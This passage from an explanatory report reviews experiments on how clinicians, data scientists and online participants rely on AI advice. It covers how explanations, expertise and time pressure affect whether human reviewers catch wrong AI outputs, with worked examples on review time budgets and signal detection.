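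Both groups were less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, radiologists by 40 percentage points and the other physicians by 38. Radiologists noticed the difference in quality more, rating the wrong advice one point lower than the correct advice on a seven-point scale, while the others rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. A reviewer's stated distrust of an AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they will reject its errors.

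Each physician saw two items with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28 percent gave the wrong diagnosis both times, compared with 42 percent of the other physicians. Another 28 percent of radiologists and 17 percent of the others rejected the wrong advice both times. Radiologists therefore went wrong on about half of these items, and the other physicians on about 62 percent.

Expertise helped, but the error rate was still high. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of these errors may have come from the difficulty of the cases. The shares of radiologists who failed both items or neither are also weak evidence that some are consistently careful and others consistently gullible. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error on each item, a quarter would fail both and a quarter neither, which is close to what happened.

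An endoscopy experiment followed how individual doctors changed their diagnoses. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analyzed the judgments of 22 endoscopists on videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Four were experts in the condition and 18 were not. They judged videos without the AI and then with it. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heatmap. Their counts give these rates:

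| Unaided judgment and AI's verdict | Experts who then changed their answer | Non-experts who then changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Doctor right, AI right | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

When the AI was right, 5 of the experts' 21 changed answers went from right to wrong, compared with 6 of the non-experts' 76. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and Roser and colleagues attribute it to experts' reluctance to trust an algorithm. But most changes in both groups were corrections, and the experts' result depends on five decisions by at most four people. People may also change their minds after watching a video a second time for reasons unrelated to the AI. In the last row, which matters more to a reviewer, there is no sign that experts resisted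 wrong advice better, although the numbers are small there too.

Roser and colleagues did not test the heatmap separately from the AI's verdict. They did find that the heatmap stayed steadily on screen for more than three seconds in 82 percent of successful corrections but in only 38 percent of changes to a wrong answer. A flickering heatmap may therefore be a useful warning to reviewers.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Thirty-four of them examined expertise, more than any other factor. Nine studies found that AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found a larger improvement for non-experts, and two found a larger one for experts. Five studies found that experts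 followed the AI less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship.

These counts measure the benefit of having an AI at all, so they are weak evidence on whether an explanation helps one group more. Each study also defined experts in its own way, such as by years in practice or subspecialty. Five studies found that explanations in general improved performance, six found no effect and two found that they worsened it. Only a few looked at explanations and expertise together. In one, when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. In another, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

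Jackson and colleagues suggest that the mixed results depend partly on how accurate the clinicians are compared with the AI. Accepting more of the AI's advice helps people who are less accurate than it is and can harm those who are more accurate. The hotel and book review experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed fit this pattern. Nearly all the evidence comes from clinicians in surveys and simulations, mostly reading images, so it may not apply to fraud analysts or moderators.

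### Does knowing machine learning protect a reviewer?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave cases much like the pneumonia example to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI and six with an image model's predictions, three of which came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

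Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate. The predictions changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage.

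One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, on which the heatmap highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, though presumably all of them knew that pneumonia is in the lungs. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Perhaps the clinicians didn't know what a heatmap shows, or knew and failed to use it. If the first were the only reason, people trained in machine learning should do much better.

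For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, along with standard tools for explaining it. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a sharp spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One saw it, was unsure of the reason, and concluded that it "makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

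Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Even with a tutorial available, fewer than 6 percent could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant. About half the participants saw scrambled explanations that showed the least important features as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Roughly two thirds of all participants rated the model favorably. Participants took about 44 minutes on average, so time pressure like that of a review queue cannot explain the result.

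The kind of model made some difference. One group saw a generalized additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other saw SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an opaque model's prediction among its features. People with the readable model interpreted the charts more accurately and were more skeptical of the model when the explanations were scrambled. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, although the two groups' charts also differed in design.

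In a study by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the links between experience and lower confidence were weak, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.27. Every participant saw a model trained on faulty data, so someone who distrusted every model would have seemed to judge it well. To show that experience helps people tell sound models from faulty ones, the researchers would have needed to include a sound model too.

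The medical evidence on this question is thin. Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that physicians who said they knew more about AI were more accurate, but the advice in that experiment was always right, so accuracy meant agreeing with it. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which knowledge of AI had no effect on performance and another in which it was harmful.

The clinicians with the biased model and the data scientists with the spike at age 38 made similar mistakes. It takes no training to know that people don't earn much more at 38 than at 37 or 39. A reviewer can know enough to catch an error and still not use that knowledge, especially when a chart or number seems to settle the question.

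### What only the reviewer knows

Reviewers often have information that the AI lacks, such as what a cardholder said on the phone. Overruling the AI should be easiest in these cases. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, they predicted the outcome, saw a recommendation from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final choice. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct prediction.

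The outcome depended on ratings of a candidate's education, experience and personality fit, with personality fit counting most. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had only the education and experience ratings. In the next 20, participants also saw the personality fit rating, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. One group saw the AI's recommendations without any reasoning. The others also saw a brief or an extensive reasoning trace, which the researchers had adapted from the model's own reasoning.

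| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, person knows more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in every group used the information only they had, and their accuracy rose by at least 15 points. But those who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with it more often and gained less from the extra rating. One line of reasoning had nearly the same effect as three. Neither deciding first nor knowing exactly what the AI was missing prevented this effect.

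The gain was probably smaller partly because showing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same information, which left less room to improve later. The higher agreement in the last 20 rounds is stronger evidence that the reasoning led people to rely less on their own knowledge. The participants were laypeople who had just learned to use the rating. Chen and colleagues note that experts might trust their own knowledge more, or might find reasoning in the language of their field more persuasive.

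### Matching reviewers to flags

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires competent overseers for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the requirement probably would not apply to the model that scored the camera order.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, usually the company that develops the system, which must design it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally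 also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act as adopted set these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so the date for a given system depends on the current version of the Act.

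Neither article defines the necessary competence. A recital singles out AI literacy, but recitals help courts interpret the law and create no duties. The experiments suggest that AI literacy alone is not enough. The data scientists who misread the charts had plenty of it, and a reviewer who understands heatmaps still needs someone who can interpret the lung images.

An organization can start by asking what a reviewer would need to know to spot an error in each type of flag. If the error is in the subject itself, such as a missed fracture, the flag should go to someone who could have made the diagnosis alone. If the warning sign is in the explanation, few reviewers will have both the medical and technical knowledge to interpret it, so a developer could turn the technical part into a written instruction, such as "if the bright area is outside the lungs, ignore the score and read the X-ray yourself."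 None of these experiments tested such an instruction, but the warning about the odd apartment in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study helped people in a similar way.

When the answer depends on local facts, the flag should go to the person who knows them, even if someone else is more senior. The hiring experiment gives a reason to leave out the AI's reasoning in these cases, or at least to compare decisions with and without it.

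Job titles are only a rough guide to who catches errors, since radiologists still erred on about half of the items with wrong advice. An organization can learn more by mixing outputs with known answers, both right and wrong, into each reviewer's queue. Each reviewer needs to see far more than two wrong outputs. Even with 20, a reviewer who accepts half of all wrong outputs could by chance accept as few as 6 or as many as 14, so a short test can identify only the very best and very worst reviewers.

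## How much explanation fits in the time available

Explanations can improve a reviewer's decision on every item and still reduce the number of harmful outputs they stop in a day, because reading the explanations leaves time for fewer items. In one experiment, fraud analysts took an average of 51.3 seconds to review a transaction without an explanation and 67.3 seconds with one kind of explanation. At those speeds, a reviewer can review 491 items in seven hours without the explanation or 374 with it.

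Suppose 480 items arrive during a shift, and the reviewer can check all of them without explanations but only 374 with them. The organization releases the other 106 unreviewed, and they are harmful as often as the rest. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful items under review that the reviewer stops. It has to rise by about 28 percent (480 ÷ 374 ≈ 1.28) for the reviewer to stop as many harmful items with explanations as without them. A reviewer who catches half the harmful items without explanations would need to catch 64 percent with them. A reviewer who already catches more than 78 percent would stop fewer harmful items with explanations, even after catching every harmful item among the 374.

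The penalty depends on how full the queue is:

| Items arriving in a day | Unreviewed without the explanation | Unreviewed with it | Catch rate needed to match 50% without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 400 | 0 | 26 | 53% |
| 480 | 0 | 106 | 64% |
| 600 | 109 | 226 | 66% |

When few items arrive, reading explanations doesn't reduce the number the reviewer can cover. Above 491 items, the reviewer leaves some unread with or without explanations, and the required catch rate stays at about 66 percent no matter how many more arrive.

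The penalty is also smaller if the reviewer starts with the riskiest items. If the 106 items left unreviewed are only a quarter as likely to be harmful as the 374 reviewed, the catch rate has to rise by about 7 percent, from 50 percent to 53.5 percent.

This calculation assumes that everyone who sees the explanation spends the extra 16 seconds on it, but reviewers choose how much of it to read.

### When checking is worth the effort

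Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat the choice of how to use an AI's answer as a weighing of effort against benefit, which people may do without noticing. A person can accept the answer with almost no effort, work it out alone, or use the explanation to check the AI. People check when it takes less effort than doing the task themselves and a right answer is worth that effort.

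Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a right answer is worth *B* to the person, and checking always finds the right answer. Accepting every answer gives the person 0.8*B* on average, while checking gives *B* minus the effort. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the effort is less than 0.2*B*. An explanation changes what the person does only if working alone takes more effort than that and checking with the explanation takes less. It makes no difference on an easy task, where working alone already takes less than 0.2*B*, or when using the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task.

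The researchers tested this account in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80 percent of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right about as often, 83.5 percent of the time. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

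| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw the highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no detectable effect in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
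| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How obvious the path made the AI's error | Overreliance was lowest, at zero, when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get the explanation | People gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

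The comparison in study 2 is the most useful one for designing a review screen. The written directions contained every step of the highlighted path but took more work to use, because people had to trace each word onto the maze. Many evidently didn't, and overreliance stayed about the same as with no explanation.

Study 4 concerns the benefit of checking. If reviewers weigh that benefit against the effort, an organization that judges them by the number of items they clear discourages checking, and one that audits their decisions encourages it. An explanation that reviewers ignore in the first organization might help in the second.

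The zero in study 3 comes from only 15 people, who each saw a few wrong suggestions. A highlighted path is also an unusually good explanation because it amounts to a complete proof. Anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, and if it does, the answer is wrong. A list of the facts that raised a fraud score contains no such visible sign of error. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that most highlighting in real systems is incomplete in this way, and that they deliberately made every explanation accurate. The studies therefore support the claim that people will use an explanation if it makes errors easy to find, but they don't show that explanations of flagged outputs usually do so.

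### Deadlines, queues and fatigue

The participants in the maze studies had no time limit, but reviewers usually have one. If each item has its own deadline, such as a payment that the merchant must accept or refuse within a minute, the reviewer can't use time saved on one item for another. In a shared queue, a reviewer can spend longer on one item by spending less on others. Fatigue can also lower the quality of decisions late in a shift, even if there is enough time for each item.

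Most experiments on time pressure have set deadlines for single items. Their results apply less directly to a shared queue, where the reviewer also has to decide which items to spend time on. None of the experiments described below lasted long enough to measure fatigue over a working day.

One effect of a deadline is to strengthen *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has already seen. Moving away from the anchor takes thought, and people tend to stop once they reach something plausible. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe this with a modified version of Bayes' rule. For a flagged output, it would be:

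odds of harm = (evidence in the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each term is a ratio that measures how strongly something favors "harmful" over "harmless". For a rational reader, all three exponents are 1. A reader who anchors has a β greater than 1 and so gives the AI's verdict too much weight. Suppose the facts of an order favor "harmless" by 3 to 1, the AI's verdict favors "harmful" by 2 to 1, and the prior odds are even. A rational reader puts the odds of harm at ⅓ × 2, or 2 to 3, and releases the order if the two kinds of error are equally bad. A reader with a β of 2 puts the odds at ⅓ × 2², or 4 to 3, and blocks it.

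In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, online workers predicted how well students would do, starting from an AI's prediction. Workers who had more time moved further from the AI's wrong predictions. The researchers then asked how to divide limited time among many cases. They had in mind systems that scan tens of thousands of company invoices a day and flag more than experts can examine at length. Their rule gives more time to cases where the AI is less confident.

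In a second experiment, this rule, together with a display of the AI's confidence, helped people reject wrong predictions that had low confidence, but overall accuracy was roughly the same as with other ways of dividing the time. The rule also has a weakness for review work, because confident errors get little scrutiny and may be the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

### Fast decisions about sick aliens

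Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) studied conditions closer to those of a queue in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants played doctors who had to treat as many sick aliens as possible, using a set of rules and a list of symptoms to choose one medicine for each. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, for an average score of 0.70. It gave a short explanation with every recommendation, naming a symptom that led to the choice.

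Some participants saw the recommendation and explanation along with the case. Others first made their own choice, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. A third group was randomly switched between these two arrangements and working without AI, and a fourth group had no AI. Participants under time pressure saw two clocks. One counted down the shift, and the other timed the 60 seconds they had for each alien. The second clock turned red when time ran out, but participants could keep working.

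In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift. The clocks did not significantly increase overreliance among people who saw the AI's recommendation first. But participants who had worked with the clocks kept up the faster pace after they disappeared, which made the comparison hard to interpret. If reviewers behave the same way, they may keep working fast in a quiet week that follows a busy one.

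The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with or without the clocks. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was not the best one.

| Arrangement | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks | Seconds per alien, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
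| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own choice first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

With a timer running, people who saw the AI's answer first worked fastest and scored about the same as the others. At their speed, a person would treat 88 aliens an hour, compared with 65 for someone who made their own choice first. The people who saw the AI's answer first also accepted 59 percent of its poorer recommendations, up from 41 percent without the timer (p = 0.008).

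The score hardly fell because relying on this AI was reasonable under time pressure. People in a hurry scored only 0.51 without it, well below the AI's 0.70, and half of the poorer recommendations still earned half a point. A reviewer may have neither advantage. Outputs are flagged because someone or something suspects them, so the AI may be wrong on them more often than usual, and releasing a harmful post earns no partial credit.

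Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how much they overrelied on the AI, and found that most people were in the same half in the first ten minutes and the last ten. With or without time pressure, the half that overrelied less did better than both the AI alone and people working alone. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, people who overrelied more scored 55 percent on hard cases when they saw the AI first and 70 percent when they chose before seeing it. The others did about equally well both ways and were faster with the AI first. One time budget may therefore suit some reviewers much better than others.

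Showing AI advice on only some items may increase overreliance. Without time pressure, people in the mixed group overrelied on recommendations shown at the start more than people who saw one on every item. Swaroop and colleagues did not find this effect under time pressure, perhaps because the pressure had already raised overreliance.

### Where in the decision the pressure falls

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer a problem before and after seeing an AI's suggestion, and varied the time allowed for each answer separately. With more time for the final answer, people were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of extra time for the first answer depended on the task. In general, people tended to keep their first answers.

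This appears to conflict with Rastogi and colleagues' finding that more time made people less attached to the AI's wrong answers. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that anchoring may explain both results. On this account, people in a hurry stay near the first answer, which was the AI's in Rastogi's experiment and their own in the other. If that is right, haste pushes reviewers toward overreliance on the AI when they see its verdict from the start, and toward underreliance when they have already committed to a view.

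These experiments all tested non-experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the prediction of a neural network trained to detect cells. In the second round, the screen also showed similar examples and marked the cells the network had detected. In both rounds, participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

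The researchers measured reliance on the AI as:

|final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If a pathologist first estimated 20 percent, the AI said 40 and the final estimate was 30, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its number. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Some of the measured movement may be ordinary inconsistency between estimates made two weeks apart. But a regression showed a similar shift, with the weight of the AI's number rising from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the pathologist's first estimate falling from 0.57 to 0.50.

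More reliance on the AI did not mean worse work on average. Under the countdown, the average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when people worked without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they worked with it. The AI may have offset some of the effect of rushing, although the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

Participants gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. A judgment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold for DNA sequencing. These switches happened equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. Their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe. But the cases were few and the errors varied widely, so the gap is only about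 1.35 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to use data from the same experiment, adds that participants' confidence in their AI-assisted estimates was almost the same with the countdown (3.63 out of 5) as without it (3.65). If reviewers are similar, asking them whether they feel rushed into agreeing with the AI will reveal little. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, so the effect may differ in size there.

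In both the alien and the pathology experiments, people saw the AI's answer and its explanation together. The experiments therefore measure how time pressure changes people's use of the two combined, and cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer.

### How long each format takes

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how long people spent on explanations that gave the same kind of information in different formats. Their analysis covers 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from a table of data, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The explanation showed which facts had influenced the suggestion, using colored table cells, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

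The time from seeing the suggestion to the final choice depended on the format. A statistical model that also took account of the participant, the case and the time spent on the first choice gave these multiples:

| Explanation | Time for the final choice, relative to no explanation |
|---|---|
| Colored cells in the data table | 1.9 times |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times |
| Paragraph of text | 4.0 times |

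The model's baseline time without an explanation was about 4 seconds, so an explanation would add about 3.5 seconds as colored cells, 9 as a bar chart and 12 as text. These figures come from a simple task with short explanations, and the multiples are more likely than the seconds to apply to other work.

Participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. An average over the whole queue therefore understates how long reviewers need for items where they disagree with the AI.

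A reviewer can have an explanation on screen for some time without reading all of it. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed it. The researchers later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well. The case was also the easiest in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. But a reviewer and an AI can agree and both be wrong, and then a warning in the middle of the explanation would probably go unread.

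Shorter explanations save time, but they can have other effects. *Less or More* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations small enough for a smartwatch. Forty-four people watched videos filmed from a wearer's point of view, and GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, recommended a next action on a digital device. A simulated watch showed no explanation, a few sentences, or four labeled items giving the person's goal, activity, object and location. Compared with no explanation, the sentences added 4.6 seconds to each decision and the four items added 1.9 seconds.

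People accepted about 7 percentage points more recommendations with the four items than with no explanation or with the sentences. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether those decisions were right, so the extra acceptances could be improvements or mistakes. They also tested a version that showed the four items automatically only when the model had low confidence and otherwise put them behind a button. This version added 2.7 seconds, so it showed no sign of saving time over always showing the items, and many participants disliked the extra step.

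### Explanations that arrive too late

Reading time also matters less if the reviewer has already decided. Mastrianni and colleagues studied this in emergency medicine, where information arrives during the decision. They played 12 spoken reports about injured children to 35 doctors and other clinicians. The reports were based on real cases that were hard for a statistical model to classify. They averaged about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after each one ended to say whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

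In some cases a simulated AI displayed the main findings as the report mentioned them, with abnormal values marked. In others it also gave recommendations at the end, three quarters of which were correct. Compared with no AI, the findings and recommendations together raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.8 (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The findings alone raised them by a factor of 1.26, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the recommendations helped. Neither display measurably slowed decisions.

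In 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared in time, the clinician then changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 of 203 decisions.

Most final answers came while the report was still playing. Of these, 64 percent were correct in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55 percent in cases with findings only, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap arises because the early answers exclude mistakes that people later corrected. The rest may be chance, in which case the recommendations could help less than the main result suggests.

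An explanation for a flagged output is like a late recommendation if it loads several seconds after the case or appears below the part of the screen where reviewers usually decide. It is as important to measure when reviewers decide as how long they take.

### Setting a time budget

The fraud example can serve to work through a procedure.

1. Divide the reviewers' available time by the number of items on a busy day, after subtracting time for breaks and phone calls. With 25,200 seconds and 480 items, the time budget is 52.5 seconds per item. If each item also has its own deadline, use whichever limit is shorter.

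2. Time reviewers on real items with and without the explanation, and keep a separate average for items on which they disagree with the AI. In the example, a review without the explanation takes 51.3 seconds. That leaves 1.2 seconds for an explanation that needs 16.

3. Shorten the explanation first. Remove facts that the reviewer can already see on the screen and statements they have no time to check. Mark the evidence on the case itself where possible, since people in the maze and student experiments handled marks faster or more reliably than text. Put any warning where someone who agrees with the AI will still see it.

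4. If the explanation still takes too long, show it on fewer items. The reviewer in the example can read the full 16-second version on 36 of the 480 items and still finish the queue. Beyond that, every three explanations take up nearly as much time as one review, so they should go to the items where they can prevent the most harm. Suppose 10 percent of items are harmful and reviewers catch half of them. On an average item, the explanation has to raise the catch rate from 50 to 66 percent to be worth more than the review time it uses. On an item with a 40 percent chance of being harmful, a rise from 50 to 54 percent is enough. Items that the reviewer would escalate anyway don't need the explanation.

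5. If many more items need an explanation, add time or cut reviews. Reading it on all 480 items would take just under nine hours, so the organization would need about two more hours of reviewing a day. Otherwise it can leave out the items least likely to be harmful, but it should decide in advance what happens to them. At the costs used earlier, where releasing a harmful output is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking unreviewed items is cheaper once more than about 9 percent are harmful.

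6. Repeat the calculation when the volume changes. At 374 items a day or fewer, the reviewer has time to read the explanation on every item. Also compare the catch rate in the first and last hours of a shift, using items with known answers, because a budget based on average speed will not reveal that tired reviewers have started to accept whatever the AI suggests.

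## How explanations lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs

Reviewers often accept more of an AI's outputs when they see explanations, either because they may have become better at recognizing right outputs or because they may have become easier to convince. Either change can raise overall accuracy, so telling them apart requires separate measures of how often reviewers accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

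### Better judgment or a lower threshold

Suppose a reviewer accepts 80 percent of correct outputs and 40 percent of wrong ones. When the outputs come with explanations, the reviewer accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 57 percent of wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, assumes that every output makes some impression on the reviewer. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer accepts any output whose impression is above their acceptance threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, discrimination is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

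d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 57% |
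| d′ | 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.1 | 1.28 − 0.18 ≈ 1.1 |
| Threshold, measured from the average wrong output | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy, if 85% of outputs are right | 77% | 83% |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 60% | 43% |

The reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones no better than before. Only the threshold for accepting an output has moved, by about 0.43 standard deviations. If the explanations had improved the reviewer's judgment, acceptance of right outputs could have risen to 90 percent while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 40 percent, for a d′ of about 1.5.

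Accuracy rises anyway because most of the outputs are right. Someone who accepted every output without looking would be 85 percent accurate, which is better than the reviewer does in either case. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer whose job is to catch the 15 percent that are wrong.

Among 1,000 outputs, the reviewer with explanations accepts 85 more right ones and about 25 more wrong ones. This reduces the total loss only if accepting a wrong output causes less than about 3.3 times the loss of rejecting a right one. With the earlier values of 100 and 10 for these losses, and no option to escalate, the total loss rises from 7,700 to about 9,400. A reviewer with the same d′ would minimize the loss by using a much stricter threshold, accepting about half of the right outputs and 14 percent of the wrong ones.

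The result also depends on the share of outputs that are right. If that share is below about 63 percent, the same shift lowers accuracy as well. When half are right, accuracy falls from 70 percent to 66.5 percent.

In this example, acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 17 points and acceptance of right ones by only 10, even though the reviewer's ability to tell them apart did not change. The reviewer already accepted most of the right outputs, so that share had less room to grow. A larger rise on wrong outputs therefore does not by itself show that an explanation has damaged a reviewer's judgment.

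### When the AI is no better than the people

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as the people, so agreeing with it more often did not automatically improve their accuracy. The tasks used the beer and book reviews described earlier and logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each group. On the reviews, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they earned the largest bonuses only by beating the AI.

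| Task | AI alone | People alone, in pilot studies | Relative gain over people alone from seeing the AI's answer and confidence | Effect of also explaining the AI's answer, when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 87% | about 9% | Less accurate |
| Book reviews | 84% | 85% | 2% | More accurate, by 5% |
| LSAT questions | 65% | 67% | 20% | Less accurate |

People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were more accurate on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they were 89 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for people working alone in the main experiment. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and, on two of the three tasks, to lower it when the AI was wrong, so the net effect was close to zero.

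The LSAT explanations were short arguments for the AI's answer, written by a researcher because no program at the time could write reasonable ones. For correct answers, the researcher condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book to two sentences at most, and for wrong answers made up supporting arguments of similar length and tone. Participants could therefore tell little about whether an answer was correct from how well its argument was written, and had to look for flaws in the logic.

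The book reviews are an exception. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that most people judged correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of the people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 percent of those answering LSAT questions.

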